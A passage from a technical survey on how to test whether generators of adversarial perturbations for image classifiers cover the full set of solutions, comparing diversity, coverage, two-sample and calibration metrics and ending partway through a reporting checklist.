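In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Arora and Zhang (2017) use the same effect in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* to estimate how many different images a generator can produce. They draw a batch of $s$ outputs, use an automatic similarity measure to find the 20 closest pairs, check those pairs for duplicates by eye, and repeat with new batches.

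If a generator has $N$ equally likely kinds of output, the chance of a repeat in $s$ draws is about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)},$$

which reaches one half at $s \approx 1.18\sqrt{N}$. For 1,000 kinds, this takes about 37 draws. The test can therefore expose a limited generator long before anyone has seen most of its outputs.

If half of all batches of size $s$ contain a repeat, the formula gives $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, which Arora and Zhang round up to $s^2$. One widely used type of GAN produced duplicate faces in half of its batches of 400, which suggests at most 160,000 different faces. Another type reached the same rate with batches of 1,000. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 reached it with batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and 500 for aeroplanes. The duplicates did not match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

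The estimate assumes that all kinds are equally likely. A generator that returns one perturbation 10% of the time and otherwise chooses among a billion others will probably repeat itself within 17 draws. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration would be a failure. That is reasonable for images of faces, but a generator should concentrate this way if its target is the worst-case perturbation.

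Continuous outputs almost never repeat exactly, so the test also needs a rule for near-duplicates. Arora and Zhang relied on human judgement and found that both it and their automatic similarity measure failed on blurry or noisy images. Many perturbations look like noise, so a tester would need a numerical rule, and the choice of rule can determine the result. Two outputs of the sign-flipping generator have a cosine of about 0.16. If duplicates must have a cosine above 0.5, the test will never find one and the number of kinds will seem unlimited, but if the threshold is 0.1, nearly every pair is a duplicate and the generator seems to have a single kind.

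Neither the Vendi score nor the birthday test can reveal a region that the generator never samples, because both depend only on the generator's outputs. For example, a set of 200 unrelated perturbations has a Vendi score of 200 whether all of them are "cat" perturbations or half are "cat" and half are "sofa".

### Precision, recall, Density and Coverage

With a reference sample, the tester can ask whether the generator produces anything close to each known solution. The usual method defines "close" by the spacing of the samples themselves. According to *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025), it dates from 2019 and replaced a version that sorted samples into clusters. Applied to $N$ reference perturbations $r_i$ and $M$ generated ones $g_j$, it has three steps:

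1. Around each $r_i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference perturbations.
2. Compute precision, the share of generated perturbations that fall in at least one of these balls.
3. Draw balls around the generated perturbations in the same way, and compute recall, the share of reference perturbations that fall in at least one of them.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that an isolated sample gets a huge ball. A few stray outputs can therefore seem to cover many reference samples that the generator never comes near. Their two alternatives use only the balls around the reference sample:

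$$\text{Density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[g_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\text{some } g_j \in B_i].$$

Density counts how many balls each output falls in, and Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one output. A perfect generator has an expected Density of 1 and, for large samples of equal size, an expected Coverage of about $1 - 2^{-k}$. This is because each of the samples nearest to $r_i$ is equally likely to be generated or reference, and $B_i$ contains no outputs only if the nearest $k$ all come from the reference sample. With the recommended $k = 5$ and 10,000 samples of each kind, the expected Coverage is 0.969. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the distribution, so it also gives a benchmark for perturbations.

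*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one image generator's Coverage rose from 0.50 at $k = 1$ to 0.88 at $k = 3$, 0.97 at $k = 5$ and 1.00 at $k = 10$. The benchmark formula predicts the same values, to two decimal places, for a perfect generator, so this rise is expected, although the paper presents it as excessive sensitivity to $k$. It is more worrying that Coverage did not distinguish the generator's images from real ones at all.

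Precision and Density would not measure whether perturbations are valid, which the tester can check directly with the classifier. If nearly all of a generator's perturbations fool the classifier but precision is low, the generator is producing perturbations unlike those in the reference sample, and the reference sample may be incomplete.

### Simple checks with known answers

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of metrics, each with one for realism and one for diversity. The pairs were nearest-neighbour precision and recall, Density and Coverage, and four later attempts to fix them. Each test used artificial distributions for which the right answer is known, usually with 1,000 samples from each. For example, the generated distribution might lose nine of its ten clusters, or have a different mean from the real one. A program compared each metric's average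 score over ten repetitions with criteria fixed for that test.

Every metric failed many of the checks. Fourteen checks tested whether a diversity metric responds correctly at all. The best metric passed seven of these, and Coverage passed five. All the metrics also changed with sample size. A later rerun with different random seeds changed seven results, so a few were probably borderline.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no metric can support an absolute verdict, such as "this generator is good", because that would require scores with a fixed meaning. In 64 dimensions, one of the realism metrics gave a perfect match about 0.5, a score that indicated poor data in fewer dimensions. They still accept using a metric to compare generators, provided that the data don't have the properties known to make it fail. Two of the checks resemble the situation with perturbations closely enough that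 the absence of those properties is hard to guarantee.

One test places the real data on the surface of a sphere and the generated data on the surface of a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre. The two sets don't overlap, so every score should be low. But in high dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.41 apart, while a generated point near the centre is only about 1 away from all of them, so it lies inside the ball around every real point. With 1,000 balls and $k = 5$, Density can reach 200, and Räisä and colleagues saw values close to that.

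Perturbations that use the full $\ell_2$ budget lie on a sphere. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, perturbations that change every value by $\pm\epsilon$ also have equal $\ell_2$ lengths. Take that length as 1, and suppose the reference sample is 10,000 nearly orthogonal solutions for a CIFAR-10 image. The ball around each solution then has a radius of about 1.37. A perturbation of length 0.7 in an unrelated direction is $\sqrt{1 + 0.49} \approx 1.22$ from every solution, so it falls in all 10,000 balls. A generator that always returned this one perturbation would get perfect scores for both precision and Coverage.

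Recall would detect this failure, because identical outputs have balls of radius zero. Symmetric recall, the lower of recall and the Coverage metric, would detect it too, and was the only diversity metric to pass the sphere check. Scaling all perturbations to the same length before comparing them would also help.

In the other relevant check, the real and generated data differ greatly in one dimension but have the same distribution in up to 1,000 others. The real data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and the generated data have a mean of 6 in the first. The two sets barely overlap, but none of the 12 metrics consistently detected the difference. With 1,000 identically distributed dimensions, the squared distance between two points from the same set averages about 2,000 and typically varies by about 90, while the shift adds only 36 to the average squared distance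 between a real and a generated point.

A perturbation's effect on a classifier may likewise depend on very few directions. Suppose half of the reference perturbations have a component towards "cat" and half have an equal component towards "sofa", while the rest of each perturbation is random. A generator that produces only the "cat" family misses half of the target, so Coverage should be about 0.5. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 perturbations of each kind, compared by pixel distance with $k = 5$, an approximate calculation gives the following scores.

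| Size of the "cat" or "sofa" component, as a share of the perturbation's length | Coverage metric when "sofa" is missing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.96 |

A perfect generator would score 0.97. Pixel distance is good enough when a fifth of a perturbation's length is in the direction that affects the classifier, but at 5% the score barely changes when the generator misses an entire family of perturbations. In the linear model, a 5% component is enough to fool the classifier if the budget is 20 times the length of the shortest perturbation that works. The metric is therefore most likely to fail when the budget is large.

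Räisä and colleagues agree that a metric can be useful without passing every check, but they argue that users must know which flaws affect their own data, because a single flaw may make a score uninformative. They also respond to the complaint that their checks are unrealistic, arguing that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. The examples above support this argument for perturbations, where full budgets and few relevant directions can easily occur together.

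### Metrics from 2025 and 2026

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to give scores an absolute meaning in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Their Clipped Coverage counts the outputs in each reference ball, gives a ball full credit only if it contains at least $k$ outputs, and rescales the total. A score of 0.4 should mean that a generator covers the data as well as a set with 40% good samples and 60% useless ones. The best CIFAR-10 generators they tested scored about 0.4.

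They also ran the checks of Räisä and colleagues. Clipped Coverage passed seven of the 14 basic ones, the same number as the best earlier diversity metric, or eight if one disputed criterion is set aside. Both Clipped Coverage and its partner, Clipped Density, failed the sphere check and the check with one differing dimension. The rescaling works when bad samples are far from the real data, but not when distance fails to separate good samples from bad ones.

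*CADMA* (2026) addresses a different weakness: the Coverage metric can count one output as covering many reference samples. It finds the largest one-to-one pairing of outputs with reference samples in which each output lies in its partner's ball. Its coverage score is the share of reference samples that are paired. Subtracting this score from the ordinary Coverage metric gives the share of reference samples that the generator reaches but does not visit often enough.

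This makes the score sensitive to calibration. Take a reference sample of 500 "cat" and 500 "sofa" perturbations, and a generator that returns 990 "cat" and 10 "sofa" perturbations. Suppose distance separates the two families cleanly. With $k = 70$, the method's default, about 78% of the "sofa" balls contain at least one of the ten "sofa" outputs, so the ordinary Coverage metric is about 0.89. One-to-one pairing matches all 500 "cat" references but only ten "sofa" references, so the new score is 0.51. In tests on Gaussian clusters and CIFAR-10 features with known answers, the average error was 0.027 for the new score, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.209 for the Coverage metric.

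Vashist and colleagues show two visibly different sets of points, each arranged as a pentagon, for which precision, recall and the Coverage metric are all exactly 1. Their alternative, the Chamfer distance, doesn't use nearest-neighbour balls. It is the average distance from each reference sample to the nearest generated one, so a lower value means better coverage. When they added increasing noise to images, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 while the Chamfer distance rose steadily. The Chamfer distance depends on sample size, falling from 10.57 to 9.56 when they compared a fixed set of photographs with 50,000 other real photographs instead of 10,000.

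None of these three metrics would detect the generator that always returns one perturbation of length 0.7. If it produces 10,000 copies, they all lie in every ball, so Clipped Coverage is perfect, and every reference sample gets a partner in one-to-one pairing. The Chamfer distance is 1.22, which is better than a perfect generator's 1.36. A blank output would score even better, at 1. Vashist and colleagues scale all features to the same length in their main comparison, and doing the same to perturbations would remove this problem.

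### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test, the subject of *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), trains a new classifier to tell generated perturbations from reference ones. The classifier is trained on part of the combined, labeled data, and its accuracy on the rest is the test statistic. As *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) explains, accuracy should be close to chance if both samples come from the same distribution. With $n$ held-out examples, half from each source, accuracy under that assumption is approximately normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. For $n = 1{,}000$, an accuracy above 0.526 is therefore significant at the 5% level.

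This test can succeed where distance fails because it learns which directions matter. In the check with one differing dimension among 1,000 others, a simple classifier that assigns each point to the source with the nearer average would be more than 99% accurate after training on 500 examples from each source. The same classifier could detect the missing "sofa" family when the component is only 5% of the length. Trained on half of the 20,000 perturbations, it would classify about 70% of the other half correctly, far above the significance threshold of 50.8%.

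A classifier's best possible accuracy depends on how much the two distributions differ. If a generator leaves out a region with probability $q$ but is otherwise perfect, the limit is $(1+q)/2$. The limit is 0.75 when the generator misses half of the target, but only 0.51 when it misses 2%, which 1,000 held-out examples will usually not distinguish from chance. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that the test works poorly on small samples, because examples used for training cannot also be used to compute the result. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence of coverage unless the test set is large and the classifier is good.

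For perturbations, the opposite problem may be more common. Since Nicholson and Emanuele's network distinguished attacks almost perfectly, a two-sample test would probably also separate a generator's outputs from a PGD reference sample by minor details, such as how many values are exactly $\pm\epsilon$. The distributions would differ, but the generator might still produce every kind of solution. High accuracy alone does not show whether any solutions are missing, or which ones.

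### Pixels, features or effects

All of these measures except the classifier test need a rule for how similar two perturbations are, and the classifier test depends on what the classifier receives as input. Pixel distance exaggerated the effect of a small shift in the striped perturbations, and Naeem and colleagues note that it does the same with photographs. Evaluators of image generators therefore compare features, which are the internal activations of a network trained on photographs.

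The choice of feature network can reverse a ranking. Vashist and colleagues compared two image generators by their Fréchet distance from real images, where lower is better. With features from Inception, an older ImageNet classifier, Drifting-L scored better than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48). With features from DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, Drifting-L scored worse (213 against 139). Similarity measures also differ in what they emphasise. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes LPIPS as reflecting mainly colour and texture, while DreamSim also responds to layout and content.

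Features from networks trained on photographs are poorly suited to comparing perturbations. Naeem and colleagues found that such features behave unexpectedly on data far from natural images, and that a network with random weights gave more sensible results for MNIST digits and sound spectrograms. If perturbed photographs are compared instead, their features may barely differ, because the photograph is the same each time and the perturbation may hardly affect a network other than the one attacked.

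The attacked model's own features do change in response to the perturbations that fool it. Variation that has no effect on the model doesn't change them, so two patterns that look unrelated count as similar if they have the same effect. However, the result depends on which layer the features come from, as does a count of mechanisms.

A tester can also compare the effects of perturbations directly. For a single image, the simplest effect is the wrong label. For universal perturbations, the tester can record the predicted labels on a fixed set of images and define the similarity of two perturbations as the share of images on which they give the same label. This measure avoids the weakness of label histograms because it compares labels image by image. It also meets the requirements of the Vendi score, which then estimates an effective number of different effects.

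Two generators show how much the choice matters. The target is again half "cat" and half "sofa" perturbations, each with a class component that has 5% of the perturbation's length and a remainder that is random. Generator A produces only "cat" perturbations but draws a new random part each time. Generator B alternates between one fixed "cat" perturbation and one fixed "sofa" perturbation, both at full length.

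| Measure | Generator A | Generator B | Perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of 1,000 outputs, pixel cosine | about 850 | 2 | about 850 |
| Coverage metric, pixel distance | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Agreement with the target's label shares | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In pixel space, A is almost indistinguishable from a perfect generator and B has collapsed, but by predicted label B is perfect and A has missed half of the target. A would be more useful for training a filter to recognise perturbations by their pixel patterns, and B for listing the mistakes the model can make.

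Which generator looks better can change again when we measure transfer to other models. Suppose the "cat" component also fools a second model and the "sofa" component does not. All of A's outputs transfer, compared with half of B's, so an attacker who cannot access the second model would prefer A. But half of the target's perturbations transfer, so B matches the target's transfer rate and A does not. Sets in which only some perturbations transfer occur in practice, for example in the MNIST experiments of Tramèr and colleagues.

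## What counts as evidence that a generator captures the whole solution set

A good test result is evidence only against failures that would have made that result worse. Validity rules out perturbations that do not work, diversity rules out repetition, coverage rules out missing regions of the solution set, and calibration rules out generating perturbations at the wrong frequencies.

Each successive property requires more assumptions to test. Checking validity requires only the classifier and a perturbation budget. Checking diversity also requires a rule for similarity, checking coverage requires a reference sample as well, and checking calibration requires a target distribution.

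### Three generators that always fool the model

Suppose a solution set has two regions, and a uniform target distribution puts 90% of its probability in the larger one. Three generators split their outputs between the larger and smaller regions 100/0, 50/50 and 90/10, and each samples uniformly within any region it visits. The diversity row in the table gives a Vendi score that treats each region as one kind of perturbation.

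| Test | 100/0 generator | 50/50 generator | 90/10 generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: outputs that fool the model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diversity: effective number of regions | 1 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Coverage: reference perturbations with an output nearby | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Calibration: outputs in the smaller region (target 10%) | 0% | 50% | 10% |

Validity does not distinguish the three generators, and the 50/50 generator scores higher on diversity than the one that matches the target. In a reference sample of 200 draws from the target, about 20 have no nearby output from the 100/0 generator. The other two generators each produce an output near every draw once they have produced enough outputs, so the coverage test detects the mismatch in the 100/0 generator but not in the 50/50 one.

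Counting outputs by region exposes the 50/50 generator. If 100 outputs followed the target distribution, about 10 would fall in the smaller region, with a standard deviation of 3. This generator puts about 50 there. Smaller errors take more outputs to detect. For an 88/12 generator, the difference from the target reaches two standard errors only at about 900 outputs.

The count would also expose the 100/0 generator, but only if the tester already knew that the smaller region existed. Knowing this requires a solution from that region, which the reference sample is meant to supply.

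### How many reference perturbations are enough

If a region holds a share $q$ of the target, then $n$ independent draws from the target all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

For a region that holds 1% of the target, 100 draws all miss with probability 0.37. A generator could therefore match every one of 100 reference perturbations and still leave out a region of that size. To bring the chance of overlooking the region below $\beta$, the tester needs

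$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-q)},$$

which is 459 draws for $q = \beta = 0.01$. A region that holds 0.1% of the target takes 4,603 draws. If there are ten regions of 1% each, 688 draws are enough to keep the chance of missing any of them below 1%.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* to check whether a network gives a chosen output throughout a box of inputs. The formula comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Wilks. If $n$ random inputs from the box all give that output, then with confidence $1 - \beta$, at least a share $1 - q$ of the box does too.

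Someone testing a generator can apply this rule twice. If 459 outputs all fool the model, validity is at least 99%, with 99% confidence. If 459 reference perturbations all have an output nearby, then for the chosen definition of "nearby", the generator misses at most 1% of the target, also with 99% confidence. The second conclusion holds only if the reference perturbations are independent draws from the target. If they come from PGD, it applies to the distribution of PGD's results instead.

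### Blind spots in the reference sample

An attack's distribution can almost entirely leave out solutions. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined training methods that constrain a network's logits (its raw class scores), such as logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale.

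| Training method | Clean images | Default PGD, one start | PGD with more and larger steps, one start | The same, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

With logit squeezing, 34% of the images had a solution that a single run of the improved attack missed but at least one of 10,000 runs found. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images for the clean-logit-pairing network. For some images, only rare starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, the probability that 459 starts all fail is 0.63.

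These figures count images on which PGD found no adversarial perturbation, whereas a coverage test looks for regions that PGD misses on images where it succeeds. The figures don't prove that PGD misses such regions, but an attack that can miss every solution for one image can presumably miss some for another.

A generator trained through the classifier's gradients may miss the same regions of the solution set as PGD. The coverage test can then give a perfect score, because every PGD reference perturbation has a generated neighbour. Agreement between such a generator and a gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of full coverage than it seems.

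A different attack does not necessarily solve the problem. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs for randomly changed inputs. It left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy, making it a stronger attack than default PGD but a weaker one than PGD with better settings. The loss surface had many local peaks, which hinder any method that climbs from a single starting point.

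### Reference samples from unlike attacks

A reference sample should combine attacks that fail for different reasons. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

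In one demonstration, a CIFAR-10 network's gradient was zero at almost every pixel value. Dividing all its class scores by a constant restored the gradient and made PGD much more effective. The division cannot change which class has the highest score, so the solution set stayed the same while the set of solutions that PGD could find changed.

Their ensemble, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. The fourth is FAB, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves towards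 a point on that surface close to the original image, and steps back towards the original whenever the label changes.

In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the reported figure in all but two cases. For 13 models, accuracy was more than 10% lower than reported. The original evaluations had evidently missed many solutions.

AutoAttack measures how many images have at least one solution, so a tester who wants a reference sample of solutions should run every attack on every image and keep all the successes. FAB and one of the PGD versions target nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is every wrong class.

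The proportions in a sample pooled from several attacks depend on how often the tester runs each attack, so the sample can reveal a region that the generator misses but cannot test calibration. Whether a missed solution counts against the generator also depends on the target distribution. FAB makes its perturbations as short as possible, while nearly all of a uniform target lies close to the edge of the budget, so a generator could match that target and still miss FAB's solutions. The comparison is fairer if the tester lengthens FAB's perturbations to the full budget and keeps those that still work.

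The overlap between two attacks gives a rough estimate of how many regions both miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. If one attack reaches 20 regions, another reaches 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimate is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$ regions, of which the two attacks together have found 25. The method assumes that the attacks succeed independently and that all regions are equally easy to find. If both attacks tend to miss the same regions, the estimate is too low, so it is better evidence that a reference sample is incomplete than that it is complete.

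### Linear models with an exact sampler

A linear model avoids the problem of blind spots because a formula describes all its solutions. As before, a perturbation works if its component $a$ along the gradient $g$ is at least $\gamma/\|g\|_2$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the perturbations that share a value of $a$ form a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 - a^2}$ in the other $d-1$ dimensions. Under the uniform target, the density of $a$ is therefore proportional to

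$$(\epsilon^2 - a^2)^{(d-1)/2} \quad \text{for } \gamma/\|g\|_2 \le a \le \epsilon.$$

An exact sampler draws $a$ from this density and picks a random direction perpendicular to the gradient. It then sets the length of the perpendicular part to $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 - a^2}\;V^{1/(d-1)}$, where $V$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. If every pixel of the original image is 0.5 and the budget $\epsilon$ is at most 0.5, every perturbed image is also a valid image.

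For a CIFAR-10-sized image and a threshold of $0.2\epsilon$, a uniform draw has an average component along the gradient of only $0.2016\epsilon$, so almost every draw lies just past the decision boundary. A generator trained for a high loss would go much further past it, and so would fail a calibration test against the uniform target even if its outputs covered every direction perpendicular to the gradient.

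The same model can reproduce the 90/10 example. If "cat" requires a component of $0.2\epsilon$ in one direction and "sofa" requires $0.2034\epsilon$ in a perpendicular direction, the "cat" region holds about 90% of the uniform target and the "sofa" region about 10%. The two thresholds differ by less than 2%.

The tester can try a coverage or frequency test on samples like these before using it on a generator. Two exact samples should pass when compared with each other, but fail once the tester removes every "sofa" perturbation from one of them. If the test cannot detect the removal here, there is little reason to trust a pass on a real network.

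Samplers with a stated target distribution need a similar check. Wang and colleagues plot 500 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples alongside the results of 500 PGD restarts. The plot can show that the two methods find different perturbations, but not which method produces them with the right frequencies. Comparing both methods with the exact sampler on a linear model would show which one does.

### Small networks with provable bounds

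Linear models have no curvature, so a generator could pass a test on them and still fail on a neural network. For small networks, verification methods can bound the solution set without relying on an attack. They work with a preimage, the set of all inputs in a given region that lead to a given output. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the perturbed images in $A_t(x)$ are the preimage of "class $t$ has the highest score".

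*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) computes an outer bound, a set that provably contains every input leading to the chosen output, so a generator cannot be missing any solutions outside it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) also computes an inner bound, made of flat-sided pieces in which every point provably gives that output. The method puts straight-line upper and lower limits on each ReLU unit, which gives linear limits on the whole network. Where these limits are too loose, it splits the region and recalculates them for each part.

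One test network has two inputs and 20 hidden units and chooses between four parking spaces. An exact method took an average of 3,175 seconds to find the preimage of a choice. PREMAP took about 1.1 seconds to find an inner bound covering an average of 94.5% of the preimage's area.

An inner bound that covers 94.5% of the preimage limits how much a reference sample drawn from it can miss. Suppose a tester draws 459 points uniformly from the bound and finds a generated point near each one. Then, with 99% confidence, the generator misses at most 1% of the bound. It could also miss the 5.5% of the preimage outside the bound, so in total it misses at most about 6.5% of a uniform target. A set of attacks provides no comparable limit. The 94.5% is itself estimated by random sampling, which is easy with two inputs.

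Image classifiers are much harder. Marzari and colleagues note that finding an exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. They accept a small error instead, using decision trees to propose boxes of inputs and random samples to check them. They define coverage as the share of the preimage's volume that the boxes contain, and error as the share of the boxes' volume that gives the wrong output. The first matches coverage of a uniform target, and the second matches one minus validity. But the method learns from random inputs, so it would find nothing where solutions are as rare as in the linear example.

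PREMAP was also tested on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 units. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.09 on the 0–1 scale, it reached 75% coverage in about six minutes, but it was approximating the set of correctly classified perturbations, not the adversarial ones. Adversarial perturbations could be a tiny fraction of the region left uncovered.

At a budget of 0.04, PREMAP's inner bound covered an estimated 100% of the allowed images, while a leading verifier could not decide whether the network was robust. Zhang and colleagues say this estimate is subject to sampling error, so it does not rule out very rare solutions, which a gradient attack might still find.

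*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to convolutional networks and allows non-uniform weights on the inputs, so a tester could use a target other than the uniform distribution. The paper also reports tests on patch attacks, which change only a small square of the image but can give those pixels any value. Because so few pixels vary, patches may be a more practical setting for known-answer tests than perturbations of the whole image.

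### Inverse problems

Scientists who solve inverse problems also need to know whether a method finds all the solutions. In an inverse problem, a known forward process turns hidden parameters into a measurement, and several sets of parameters can give the same measurement. For adversarial perturbations, the classifier corresponds to the forward process, the wrong label to the measurement, and the perturbation to the hidden parameters.

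Ardizzone, Kruse and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Inverse Problems with Invertible Neural Networks*, test separately whether a solution reproduces the measurement and whether the spread of solutions is right. One of their tasks is to infer properties of body tissue, such as its oxygen level, from the light it reflects. For re-simulation error, they run the forward process on a method's most probable solution and compare the result with the original measurement. For calibration error, they build regions that should contain a parameter's true value with a stated probability, then count how often the regions contain it over 5,000 test measurements. The error is the median gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

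Two of the networks, a conditional variational autoencoder and an invertible network, had nearly the same re-simulation error (0.314 and 0.327), but their calibration errors were 2.19% and 0.34%. Testing only re-simulation, the counterpart of validity, would have missed this more than sixfold difference in calibration error.

The experiment also shows how a method can get the spread wrong for a quantity that does not affect the measurement. The measurement contained no information about the thickness of the tissue layer, so the correct distribution for thickness was the one assumed before measuring. The invertible network reproduced that distribution, but two other methods returned a roughly bell-shaped one, as if the measurement had narrowed the possibilities. Similarly, a generator could produce perturbations that all fool the classifier but vary too little in the part the classifier ignores.

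*Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (2025) reports only re-simulation error, on the grounds that comparing a prediction with one of several possible solutions is ill-posed and that the difference between the distributions is intractable to estimate. This reasonably tests whether solutions work, but a method that returned only one correct solution per problem would also score well. The paper also has to allow for errors in its learned forward model, which someone testing adversarial perturbations can avoid by running the attacked classifier itself.

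When samples from the true distribution are available, researchers can compare them with the generator's samples. *Benchmarking Invertible Architectures on Inverse Problems* (2021) obtains true samples by rejection sampling, which draws parameters at random and keeps those that reproduce the measurement. It then calculates the mismatch between these and each model's samples across 1,000 measurements, and reports re-simulation error separately. For perturbations, rejection sampling is practical only when solutions are common, as in very small networks.

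### Calibration tests that need one true draw per image

Another family of tests needs only one true draw for each of many measurements. Simulation-based calibration chooses parameters at random, simulates a measurement from them, and uses the method under test to draw, say, 99 samples given that measurement. If the method is right, the true value of a parameter is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the samples. An excess of extreme ranks over many simulations suggests that the samples are too narrowly spread. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, point out that simulation-based calibration checks one dimension at a time, so it can miss errors in how parameters vary together.

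Their own test, TARP, uses distances in the full space. Applied to perturbations, it would work as follows. For each image, take one draw $\delta^*$ from the target, $n$ generated perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ and a reference point $r$, and compute the share of generated perturbations that are closer to $r$ than $\delta^*$ is:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\|\delta_j - r\|_2 < \|\delta^* - r\|_2\big].$$

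If the generator matches the target, $\delta^*$ is another draw from the same distribution, so over many images $f$ should be below 0.1 for a tenth of them, below 0.5 for half, and so on.

Lemos and colleagues prove a converse: under some conditions on the densities, the two distributions are the same if these frequencies are right at every level and for every way of placing the reference points. In an experiment with 256 unknown values, on reconstructing distorted images of galaxies, the test distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased one using 500 simulated images.

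The most important condition for using this test on adversarial perturbations is that $\delta^*$ must be drawn from the target distribution. Such draws can be obtained for linear models and some small networks. If $\delta^*$ comes from PGD instead, a pass means only that the generator imitates PGD.

The proof also requires the generator to have positive density wherever the target does. NAG's outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions, so NAG does not meet this condition when the target is uniform over the solution set. A failed test would still be informative, but the proof would not justify relying on a pass.

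The test result also depends on how the reference points are placed. Lemos and colleagues tested a method that ignored the measurement and always sampled from the prior. It passed when the reference points were independent of the measurement but failed when they depended on it. Similarly, a generator that ignored the image could pass if the reference points were independent of the image and its frequencies were right on average over all images.

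Image-dependent reference points can also help in high dimensions. Consider again the CIFAR-10 target with equal shares of "cat" and "sofa" perturbations and a class component of 5%, and the generator that produces only the "cat" family. Suppose all perturbations have the same length. With a random reference point, the missing "sofa" family barely affects the distances. If the tester instead places the reference point along the "cat" direction for each image, $f$ exceeds 0.9 on about 52% of images, compared with 10% for a perfect generator. The tester must choose this point without looking at $\delta^*$.

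*Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) uses TARP to compare samplers and summarises each result as the average gap between the expected and observed frequencies. This average is useful for comparison, but a gap of zero for one choice of reference points would not prove that a sampler matches the true distribution, because the theorem requires the frequencies to be right for every choice.

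### Training on the generated perturbations

Some researchers offer adversarial training as indirect evidence, arguing that if a model becomes robust after training on a generator's outputs, those outputs must have represented the solution set well. An experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows why such evidence is hard to obtain. They retrained VGG-F on a pool of ten universal perturbations for five extra passes through the data. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving a perturbation from the pool, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the classifier. After retraining, the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

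Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations for the retrained network, and the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not lower it below 76.2%. Each round changes the network and therefore its solution set, so none of these rates measures how much of the original set the first ten perturbations covered.

The inference can fail in both directions. A pool that covered every solution for the original network could still leave the retrained network with new weaknesses, and a narrow pool could produce a large gain if many solutions share a mechanism, as the 25 orthogonal perturbations do in the linear example.

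The experiment would be more informative if the tester kept a copy of the original network and tried each newly computed perturbation on it. A perturbation that fools the original network belonged to the original solution set, so if it is far from everything in the pool, the pool did not cover it. If it fools only the retrained network, retraining created or exposed a different solution, which does not count against the pool's coverage.

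### A reporting checklist

A claim that a generator captures the whole solution set should come with:

- the exact model, images, norm and budget, and the rule for success, including the required fooling rate for universal perturbations;
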